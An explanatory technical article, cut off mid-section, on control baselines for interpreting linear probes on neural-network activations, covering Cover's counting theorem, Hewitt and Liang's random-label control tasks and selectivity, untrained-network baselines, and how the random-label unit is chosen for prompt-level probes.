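# Control baselines for linear probes: random labels, difference-in-means and vocabulary-only classifiers

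## What a linear probe measures and how it can mislead

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. Without changing the network, they run it on inputs whose answers they already know, record the numbers it computes along the way, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the answer. Early probes were mostly used to study linguistic structure, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. More recent probes test for properties that matter for safety, such as whether a statement is true, a response is deceptive, or a request is harmful.

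Linear probes are appealing largely because they need only a few hundred labelled examples to train and one dot product per input to run. Interpreting the result is harder, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. Three controls that need equally little data and compute catch the most common of these reasons: retraining the probe on random labels, replacing it with the difference between the two classes' average activations, and training a classifier that is given only the words of the input.

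### From a prompt to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation at that layer and position. The list's length d, called the model's width, is in the thousands. For example, it is 3,584 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available model of moderate size.

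Suppose someone wants to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They collect prompts such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?", label each by hand, pick a layer, and boil each prompt down to a single vector x, for instance the activation at the last token or an average over the last few. The probe then computes

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where the weights w and the offset b are the only things it has learned. Geometrically, the points with score zero form a flat boundary, w is the direction at right angles to it, and the score is the distance of x from the boundary (positive on one side, negative on the other) multiplied by the length of w. An activation can move a long way parallel to the boundary and the score will not budge.

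Most linear probes get their weights from logistic regression, which turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 becomes a probability of one half that the request is harmful, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training searches for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, doubling its w and b always improves the fit, so without a penalty the weights would grow for as long as the training ran.

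A probe should be scored on held-out data, meaning prompts that were not used to fit it. The test is less informative when those prompts closely resemble the training prompts. For example, if the training set contains the question about killing a Python process, a test question about killing a Linux process is hardly new. It is safer to hold out whole families of related prompts.

Researchers report the held-out result as accuracy or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC). Accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of a threshold, normally zero. It depends on the threshold and on the mix of classes. With 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, a classifier that labels every prompt harmless has an accuracy of 56%. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance,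 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 is an inverted ranking.

Changing a probe's threshold can change its accuracy without changing its AUROC. Suppose three harmful prompts score 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.1, −0.8 and −1.5. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is four out of six. Moving the threshold to −0.5 raises accuracy to five out of six, while the AUROC stays at 0.89.

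AUROC also rises more slowly near the top of its range as the gap between the classes grows. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) derives an exact conversion for the case where both classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width: AUROC = Φ(d′/√2). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d′ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98.

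### Decodable, represented, used

Say the harmful-request probe reaches an AUROC of 0.9 on held-out prompts. People tend to slide from there through three conclusions of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that harmfulness is decodable, meaning that a linear classifier can predict it from these activations on inputs it was not trained on. This nearly restates the measurement, but decodability can be weak or strong. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls it weak when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and strong when the same probe still works, without retraining, after the experimenter changes the input factors that the property depends on. Testing the harmful-request probe for strong decodability would mean replacing "a person" with "a Python process" and checking that the score drops.

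A stronger conclusion is that the network represents harmfulness as such. This is usually taken to mean that harmfulness has its own direction in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such claims are well-defined only once one fixes the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the evaluation data. Its best illustration of why the definition matters is a small network that other researchers had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black stone were only 62–75% accurate. In the same network, probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. The two labellings carry the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but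 converting one into the other means flipping the answer on every other move, which a weighted sum cannot do.

So the poor score on white and black did not show that the network lacked a representation of the board. A good score can also mislead, because the experimenter's label may only correlate with what the network encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be detecting word frequency instead. Similarly, the label "harmful" correlates with violent subject matter, an alarming tone, and whatever the model's developer has trained it to refuse. A direction for any one of these could produce an AUROC of 0.9.

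A probe's score does not directly show that the network uses the property to produce its output, which is the strongest conclusion a reader might draw. Activations can contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) describes a model that has to decide whether a user's stored preference applies to a task. On examples where the model should have set the preference aside, the probe could classify the case correctly and with high confidence, yet the model's own behaviour was often wrong. Having the information was not enough for the model to behave correctly, though it may still have used some of it. Testing whether a model uses the information requires intervening on its activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features that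 a truth probe weighted heavily but that ranked low in their effect on the model's output. This flipped about 6% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with up to 27% for features that ranked high in both probe weight and effect on output.

How many of these steps are needed depends on the probe's purpose. A filter that flags dangerous requests needs only decodability, as Barez and colleagues point out, provided that it holds on the inputs the filter will receive. Explaining why the model refuses a request requires all the steps.

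### How much a linear probe can fit

A linear classifier is restrictive in two or three dimensions but mostly isn't in several thousand. Its freedom can be counted exactly for any number of dimensions.

Take N points in d dimensions and give each one of two labels. There are 2^N ways to do it. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how many of these labellings a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce without error:

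C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d−1

The formula holds when the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding the points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the first N points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. It remains separable with both labels exactly when some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N, d−1) labellings allow both labels. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and expanding this recursion gives the sum.

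With N = 4 and d = 2, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. For example, suppose four points lie on a circle around the origin at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. A line through the origin can produce the eight labellings in which the label changes at most once from the first point to the fourth, such as + + + − or + − − −, but it can't produce the others, such as + − + +.

Eight of the sixteen labellings are separable, and the fraction is one half whenever N = 2d, because the sum then covers exactly half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. Cover (1964) took two random patterns per adjustable weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report that preceded the famous paper. In high dimensions the separable fraction drops abruptly around N = 2d, from nearly all labellings with 10%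 fewer points to almost none with 10% more. When N is no larger than d, the sum covers the entire row and the count is 2^N, so every labelling is separable.

A real probe also has the offset b, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. This is equivalent to adding a coordinate that always equals 1, so d becomes d + 1 in the formula. The probe can then produce up to 14 labellings of four points in the plane instead of 8. For the four points on the circle, it can produce every labelling except the two alternating ones (+ − + − and its reverse).

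Tsatsos trained a linear probe on the 3,584-dimensional activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 450 prompts. With far fewer prompts than dimensions, the probe can perfectly fit any of the 2^450 possible labellings, including random ones, if the points are in general position. The chance of perfectly fitting random labels would fall to one half only at about 7,170 training prompts. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the labelled property.

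Researchers commonly subtract the average activation before fitting, which makes the 450 vectors sum to zero and therefore linearly dependent. This strictly violates the general position condition, but the offset b makes up for it. A more serious exception arises when the activations lie in a subspace of much lower dimension. The theorem then applies with the dimension of the subspace, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes, so if 450 prompts filled only 100 dimensions, practically no random labelling would be separable. Real activations probably seldom lie exactly in such a subspace, but many directions carry very little variation, and a boundary that relies on them needs large weights, which the penalty in logistic regression discourages. Cover's count doesn't determine which of the existing boundaries the training procedure finds.

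For the same reason, a probe has to be judged by its held-out score. With a 451st prompt, there are still fewer points than dimensions, so a boundary that fits the first 450 perfectly can put the new one on either side. Cover calls such a point ambiguous. If the probe still classifies new prompts correctly, something systematic must connect them with the old ones.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.710–0.770 for probes for correctness in medical question answering. Probes retrained on randomly shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers, which is about chance. The highest single value among the shuffled probes was 0.622, presumably because the best of many noisy layers will beat chance by luck. For the same reason, picking a layer by its test score tends to overstate how well a probe works.

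### Rival explanations of a good score

Something systematic, then, connects the training prompts with the test prompts. It need not be the network's grasp of harm.

A probe's high accuracy on held-out data may come from memorised labels if the test set repeats pieces of the training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this on part-of-speech tagging. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained a linear probe to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. On sentences outside the training set, the probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, compared with 97.2% for real parts of speech. It could do this because most of the words in those sentences had also appeared in training, and it had learned the tag for each word. The same can happen with a set of harmful prompts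 built from a few templates. Control tasks with random labels test for this kind of memorisation, and the selectivity score measures it by subtracting the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones.

A probe's score can also be accurate while its direction is misleading, because of how the probe was fitted. For example, harmful and harmless prompts might differ only in the first coordinate of their activations, while a nuisance such as prompt length adds the same amount to the first and second coordinates. The second coordinate alone then carries no information about harm, but logistic regression will still give it a large negative weight, because subtracting it from the first cancels the nuisance. The probe's direction ends up about 45 degrees away from the line that joins the two class averages. This makes the probe a better detector, but it would be a mistake to take w for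 the network's own "harm direction". With far more dimensions than examples, the fit can just as easily exploit nuisances that exist only by accident in the training sample. Difference-in-means probes control for this effect because they take their direction straight from the two class averages, without optimisation.

A probe can also succeed by detecting keywords. If most of the harmful prompts contain "kill" or "bomb" and few of the harmless ones do, the probe can use those words to predict the label, since activations carry plenty of information about which words the model has just processed. Shuffling the labels doesn't expose this, because it breaks their link to the words as well as to harm. The shuffled probe falls to chance whether the real one detected harm or the word "bomb". The medical study therefore goes too far when it concludes from its shuffled labels that the probe reads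 "the correctness signal, not spurious structure". A vocabulary-only classifier addresses the keyword explanation by measuring how well the words predict the label without any activations.

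## Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels expose a probe's memorisation only if they meet two conditions. First, the network must have had no chance to learn them, or the control would measure the network as well as the probe. Second, a probe that memorises must be able to predict them correctly on new text, or its held-out score would stay at chance however much it had memorised. Labels shuffled example by example meet only the first condition. The random tags that Hewitt and Liang used to probe ELMo meet both, because each word keeps its tag wherever it occurs.

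They worried that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough labels can learn anything from them that it could have learned from the text itself. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures. The classifier may learn to recognise what is in them, but that wouldn't show that the camera had learned to do so.

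The post also gives a toy example in which linguists sort the words of a small language into three classes, Q, R and S, but the network's activations distinguish only two groups, with R and S in the same group. A probe given only the group can't separate R from S, and its errors reveal that the network doesn't distinguish them. But real activations also encode the identity of the current word, so the probe can memorise which words belong to R and which to S, and its high score then hides the network's failure to distinguish the two classes.

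### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that every occurrence of a word (a token) has the same label as every other occurrence of that distinct word (its type). Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently.

To build a control task, one draws a "control behaviour" C(v) for every word type v in the vocabulary V, then relabels each token in the training and test sentences according to the behaviour of its type. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the same two steps with the part-of-speech corpus MasakhaPOS.

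For part-of-speech tagging, C(v) is one of the 45 tags in the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of news text. If the tag drawn for "run" is "preposition", then "run" is labeled a preposition everywhere, even though its real tag depends on the sentence (a noun in "a run", a verb in "they run"). Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, though they note that the exact distribution isn't crucial.

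Their second task needed a less direct construction. In dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. In "The dog chased a cat", the parent of "The" is "dog", and the parent of both "dog" and "cat" is "chased". ("Chased" itself is the root of the sentence and doesn't count towards the score.) The answer is a position in the sentence, and a fixed random position such as 17 would make no sense in a sentence of five words. So C(v) is one of three rules that work at any length, each equally likely:

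- attach the word to itself
- attach it to the first word of the sentence
- attach it to the last word of the sentence

If "the" is randomly assigned the last rule, "dog" and "cat" the first, and "a" the second, then the control parent of "The" is "cat", the control parent of "a" is "The", and "dog" and "cat" are their own parents. These arrows don't form a grammatical tree, but they don't need to, since the score counts each word separately.

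Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Both accuracies come from the same kind of probe, trained the same way on the same activations, and only the labels differ.

### What a perfect memoriser scores

Even a probe with unlimited memory can't get every control label right. Let s be the share of test tokens whose word type also occurs in the training text. A perfect memoriser gets all of these right. For the other tokens it has nothing to go on, because the labels of the words it knows carry no information about the labels of the words it doesn't. Its best option is to guess the most common label, which is right with some probability c. Hence

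ceiling = s + (1 − s) × c

If 90% of test tokens belong to word types seen in training and there are two equally likely labels, the ceiling is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. With 45 equally likely tags, it would be 90.2%. To reach the ceiling, the probe must also be able to identify the word from each activation.

Suppose two hypothetical probes, A and B, are tested on the two-label version. A scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones, while B scores 96% and 60%. A is slightly more accurate on the real labels, but its selectivity is only 2 points, compared with 36 for B. A has reached the ceiling on the random labels, which means it can memorize a label for every word it has seen. It could therefore have got most of its 97% by memorizing the real labels.

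B stores much less. If it has memorised the random labels for a share m of the test tokens and guesses the rest, its control accuracy is m + (1 − m)/2. Setting this to 0.6 gives m = 0.2. A probe that can look up only a fifth of the tokens can't have reached 96% by lookup alone, so it must be using something that many words have in common. A could have memorised, but we don't know that it did, and the activations it reads may be as informative as B's.

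Selectivity isn't comparable between tasks with different numbers of labels. With two balanced labels, a probe that memorises nothing still gets about 50% on the control, so selectivity can't go much above 50 points. With 45 tags, such a probe gets a much lower control accuracy, so selectivity can be much higher.

### The experiment on ELMo

ELMo computes a vector for each word from its letters, then passes these vectors through two layers of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, here in both directions. Hewitt and Liang took a version trained on 5.5 billion words and recorded the activations of its first LSTM layer on the Penn Treebank. They trained their probes on 39,832 sentences and scored them on a separate development set.

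The linear probe computes 45 weighted sums of the activation, one per tag, and predicts the tag with the highest sum. The comparison probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a nonlinear probe that computes 1,000 weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and computes the tag scores from the results.

The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP, the more powerful probe, was therefore only 0.1 points better on the real tags but more than 21 points better on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags may come more from the probe than from ELMo.

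A linear probe presumably scores well on random labels by memorising the labels of the few thousand common words that make up most of any text. By Cover's count, it should not be able to fit random labels for all the word types in the treebank, because there are tens of thousands of them, far more than ELMo has dimensions.

Lookup alone, without a network, also gets most of the real tags right. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that giving each word its most frequent tag from the training text was correct for 89.9% of tokens on the same treebank. Only about 7 points of a 97% score therefore depend on anything beyond the word itself.

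Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes made by ten linear probes and ten MLP probes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns that modify other nouns, as in "rental equipment", but worse at singular proper nouns. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", they often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, apparently because it is part of a name and ends in -s. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picks up signs of plurality and of proper nouns separately and combines them itself, which would make it a less faithful guide to what ELMo represents, but they didn't test this.

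On dependency edges, the simplest probe was a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their activations together through a weight matrix. It found the real parent for 89.0% of words and the control parent for 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of -0.7. The control task is in some ways easier, because its answer is always one of three positions, while the real parent can be almost any word in the sentence.

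On real edges, an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy, nearly five points more than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude from this gap that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that one might then accept a more powerful probe and limit its ability to memorize in other ways.

### Limiting what the probe can memorise

Researchers usually limit overfitting by regularising a probe until its training and test scores are close. This does little against word-level memorisation, because the labels a probe memorises for words still apply when those words appear in new sentences. A probe can therefore score almost the same on training and test data while relying largely on memorised word labels.

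Hewitt and Liang therefore measured how several restrictions affected selectivity. The table gives selectivity in points under the default settings, with dropout, and with the best restriction they picked by hand for each probe.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout | Hand-picked restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
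| Part of speech, MLP with two hidden layers | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with one hidden layer | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with two hidden layers | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

For part-of-speech tagging, the restriction that worked best was a tiny hidden layer. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer MLP's accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. The linear probe has no hidden layer to shrink, but making it compute ten weighted sums first and derive all 45 tag scores from those lowered its accuracy on random tags to 64.0%, with 97.0% on real tags. These restrictions plausibly hurt accuracy more on random tags because real tags follow patterns that fit into ten numbers, whereas thousands of independent random draws have no pattern to compress.

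Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also improved selectivity at the right strength, especially for dependency edges. Training on fewer sentences (4,000 or 400) helped with part-of-speech tagging, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. But part of that gain is automatic, because with fewer training sentences, more of the test words are new to the probe. This lowers the highest possible control accuracy even if the probe memorises just as well. On dependency edges, the smaller training sets reduced accuracy on the real task too much.

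Dropout was the most popular restriction at the time. It sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden values to zero at each training step (40% in the runs shown in the table). It made three of the four MLPs less selective, perhaps because word identity is spread over so many coordinates that enough of it survives dropout. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech tagging but made the MLPs for dependency edges more selective.

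The bilinear probe is an exception to this verdict on dropout. Hewitt and Liang write that their hand-picked settings beat dropout in every case, but this probe was more than twice as selective with dropout (16.7 points) as with those settings (7.9). (Their text also mistakenly gives 16.7 as the probe's default selectivity.) It is safer to conclude that no single restriction works everywhere and that one has to measure selectivity to find out which one does. Linear probes do well partly because they are fairly selective without any such search.

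### Comparing with an untrained network

A control task measures what the probe can do by itself. It doesn't measure how much of the result comes from the network's training rather than from the input words and the network's architecture. One can measure that by running the same probe on an untrained network with random weights.

Zhang and Bowman made this baseline prominent, though they credit Conneau and colleagues with using it earlier in a study of sentence vectors. Zhang and Bowman compared LSTMs trained on several tasks, including translation and next-word prediction, with untrained LSTMs. Their part-of-speech probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units.

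With all the labelled sentences, the best trained network reached 97.0% accuracy and the untrained one 93.7%, so training appeared to add only about three points. With 1% of the labelled sentences, the best trained network still reached 94.8%, but the untrained one fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag in the same small dataset.

Their explanation was that an untrained network scrambles its input but loses little of it. The activation at each word still contains traces of that word and its neighbours, and with enough labelled examples a classifier can memorise which combinations go with which tag. They tested this by training classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a single activation. Classifiers were more accurate on activations from the untrained networks than on those from any trained network. Training had evidently made the networks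 discard some detail about individual words, while making parts of speech easier to learn from few examples.

A single untrained network is a thin basis for comparison, since another random draw might score differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the baseline into a statistical test. (The title refers to a neuroscience study that found seemingly meaningful brain activity in a dead fish.) One resets the network's weights at random B times, trains a probe on each version and computes

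p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, at most four of the random networks may match the trained one if p is to stay below 0.05.

The paper applies this to BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The sentiment result is based on 1,000 sentences, and failing a significance test doesn't prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The layers that failed the parts-of-speech test still contain information about parts of speech, since the baseline measures only what training adds. According to the paper, much of that information is already present in the vectors that represent the input words,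 and it survives a pass through random layers.

It also matters which weights are randomised. In another of the paper's experiments, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The control kept the trained input vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but if we compared them only with chance, we would also credit them with the information already in the input vectors.

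### Comparing layers

Researchers often use probes to ask which layer of a network represents a property best, usually by comparing accuracies. Hewitt and Liang tried this with ELMo's two LSTM layers and with a third network, Proj0, which keeps ELMo's trained word vectors but passes them through an untrained LSTM. These are the results for linear part-of-speech probes, with the control accuracies worked out from the other two columns:

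| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained LSTM) | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probing ELMo's first layer gives accuracy 0.6 points higher than probing its second, which is barely better than the untrained network. With an MLP probe, the untrained network scores 97.1% and the second layer 97.0%. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

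The second layer, however, is 5.4 points more selective than the first and 10.8 points more selective than Proj0, because its probe does much worse on random tags. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there relies less on lookup and more on what the network has computed from context. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may just reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

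The blog post says that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better. That seems right, since nearly all of the gain in selectivity comes from the fall in control accuracy. Selectivity could rise just because a layer encodes word identity less well, even if it represents parts of speech no better. The pattern is also less uniform than the paper claims. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on the second layer than on the first (6.2 points against 6.7), although the MLP was more selective on the second.

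The effect is stronger in newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied the same one-label-per-word control to 25 language models, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters. One task was to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. At the very bottom of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear probe got 91.2% of English inflections right with a selectivity of only 4.1 points, so it must have got about 87% of the random labels right too. A quarter of the way up, accuracy was only modestly higher, at 97.1%, but selectivity had risen to 51.6 points because the probe's accuracy on random labels had fallen to about 46%.

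Linear probes were also generally more selective than MLPs in these models, as they had been on ELMo, with some exceptions in Turkish. Selectivity stayed low on the study's other task, predicting a word's lexeme (its dictionary entry, so that "walk" and "walked" share a label). Li and Subramani attribute this to surface correlations. But "walked" belongs to "walk" in almost any sentence, so the real label is nearly a fixed function of the word, like the random one. A probe that can easily identify words will predict both labels well, and selectivity will be low even if the network represents lexemes perfectly.

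## Choosing what to randomise in language-model probes

Hewitt and Liang's probes labelled words, most of which had already appeared in training when they came up in the test sentences, but a probe for harmful requests labels whole prompts, which rarely repeat.

If each prompt gets its own random label, the share s of test items seen in training is zero, so the ceiling from the previous section, s + (1 − s) × c, falls to c, or 50% with two equally common labels. The ceiling is the same for a linear probe and an MLP with a million hidden units. If both get 90% of the real labels right, both have a selectivity of 40 points, which is just their accuracy above chance. A control measures memorisation only if the unit given a random label, such as a word, position, topic or template, occurs in both the training and the test data.

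### Finding a unit that recurs

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* uses a control task for parts of speech. Control tasks assign random labels to words, so for its sentence-level task, sorting news articles by topic, it instead compares the probes with probes on an untrained LSTM. In Luganda, some layers of the pretrained models did worse than this baseline. For names of people and places, the baseline is a copy of each model with random weights, because a name can span several words and it isn't obvious whether the random label should belong to each word or to the whole name.

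An untrained network doesn't measure memorisation, though. To do that with one label per prompt, one has to find something that many prompts share.

Suppose 500 prompts come from 20 templates with 25 prompts each, and ten of the templates are harmful. If prompts from every template appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can succeed by recognising the template. To check for this, researchers can assign each template a random label, give that label to all 25 of its prompts and retrain the probe. A control accuracy of 95% would mean that the probe can memorise a label for each template, so its score on the real labels may also come from memorisation. Holding out whole templates removes this shortcut, but it also makes the control useless, because any probe will then score at chance on the random labels.

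With only 20 templates, random labels often correlate with the real ones by chance. If each label goes to ten templates at random, the random labels match the real ones on at least 12 templates in about a third of draws. A probe could then get at least 60% of the control labels right just by detecting harm. In another third of draws, the labels match on at most 8 templates, which helps the probe equally because it can learn the reverse rule. Giving each random label to five harmful and five harmless templates avoids this problem.

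The unit shared between training and test data can also be a single word. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe read the activation at the last token before the verb in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. No sentence opening occurred in both training and test data, so a random label for each opening would have been useless. They instead assigned a random label to each opening's last token, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", because the same token ends many different openings.

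The last token was a sensible choice of unit because it predicts the real label rather well. Guessing the most common label for each last token was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing plural and about 93% for the probe. This is probably because every sentence in the dataset had at least one noun between the subject and the verb that differed in number from the subject. A singular noun just before the verb is therefore a good sign that the verb is plural.

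### Random labels for words

The African-languages study gave each word type a random label and probed seven models with an MLP with 50 hidden units. At each model's best layer, selectivity ranged from 31 to 43 points in isiXhosa but only from −0.8 to 7.6 in Igbo. The study attributes the low values to the scarcity of Igbo and related languages in the models' training data.

Selectivity also depends on how often words recur. isiXhosa builds long words from many parts, so a larger share of its test words is probably new to the probe. This lowers the highest accuracy the probe can reach on the control task and raises selectivity, however well the network represents the language. Differences between models tested on the same language are easier to interpret because the words are the same.

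Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used the same control on a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each number will stand for something recognisable. Theirs turned the 4,096 numbers at layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B into 131,072. A linear probe on the longer list got 88% of real parts of speech right and 54% of random ones. (They also report macro F1, an average over the tags, as 0.42 for the control and 0.97 for the real probe. The second figure seems to be a slip, since their results table has 0.78.)

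The gap of 34 points makes it unlikely that the probe memorised a separate tag for every word. Bondielli and colleagues go further and conclude that word identity plays a minor role, but their own baseline contradicts this. A probe on the model's input vectors, which represent each token before any layer has added context, also scored 88%, so the token alone was enough to match the sparse autoencoder. A probe can use word identity without memorising each word's tag, because similar words have similar input vectors. It can learn what nouns have in common and apply it to nouns it has never seen, without using the rest of the sentence.

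### Random labels for positions

When a probe reads many activations from the same text, it may be able to predict the label from each activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to deal with this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where they probed the chains of thought (written-out reasoning steps) of two models on 25 tasks.

They let the model reason about a question and recorded the activation at every token of its chain of thought. Then they asked the same question again, told the model to answer without reasoning, and replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with one from the chain. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the chain's activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone, and split the data by question so that no test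 question's chain appeared in the training set.

Activations early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore work out the position and predict that position's success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- Every activation at a given position gets the same random label, whatever the question. Position 17, for example, might always be "recovering".
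- The real labels stay, but they are shuffled among the activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate while it becomes random which questions succeed there.

To illustrate the second control, suppose there are two positions with 100 activations each, and that 60 recover the answer at the first position and 20 at the second. A probe that uses only the position will give every activation at the first position the same high score and every activation at the second the same low one. Its AUROC is 0.71, counting ties as half. Shuffling labels within each position doesn't change this, because the counts of 60 and 20 stay the same. But a probe that had done better by distinguishing between activations at the same position would lose that advantage.

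The table gives the average AUROC over the 25 tasks, with selectivity in brackets.

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 (0.221) | 0.552 (0.284) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 (0.197) | 0.532 (0.263) |

The scores on the first control show that the probe can read position to some extent. The second control better indicates how much this helped on the real task, because it preserves the real data's relation between position and success. Success rates by position gave scores only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so they can't account for scores of about 0.8. Selectivity on the second control was positive for all 50 probes (25 tasks in two models).

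Neither control rules out that the probe scores well by detecting easy questions. If most activations in an easy question's chain recover the answer, the probe could do this without distinguishing between activations in the same chain. Shuffling labels across questions removes this pattern from the control, so the pattern can raise the real probe's score above the control's. Shuffling labels within each question could test this explanation, because it would keep every question's success rate.

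Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. They dropped the first control from this test because the random label of position 17 in one task is unrelated to its random label in another, so the probe would score at chance however well it read positions. They kept the second control because early positions might do better in every task. Its probes scored 0.518 and 0.507 on other tasks, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

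### Negative scores

A mismatch between the control and the data split can also produce selectivities that look impressive but mean little. Besides verbs, Wang and colleagues probed for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. Five of these properties were numbers, such as how common a token is or how likely it is to follow the token before it. For numbers the usual score is

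R² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, one that does only as well as guessing the average has an R² of 0, and one that does worse has a negative R².

The control assigned a random value to each token, pair of tokens or triple of tokens, depending on the property. But the data had also been split so that no token, pair or triple that was a target in training was also a target in the test. The control probe therefore had no way to predict the test values, and its R² was negative throughout training. Selectivity is the real R² minus the control R², so it came out higher than the real R².

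How negative the control gets depends on how much the probe's predictions vary. If they are unrelated to the true values and have the same average, the squared error is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the predictions, so

R² = −(variance of predictions) / (variance of true values)

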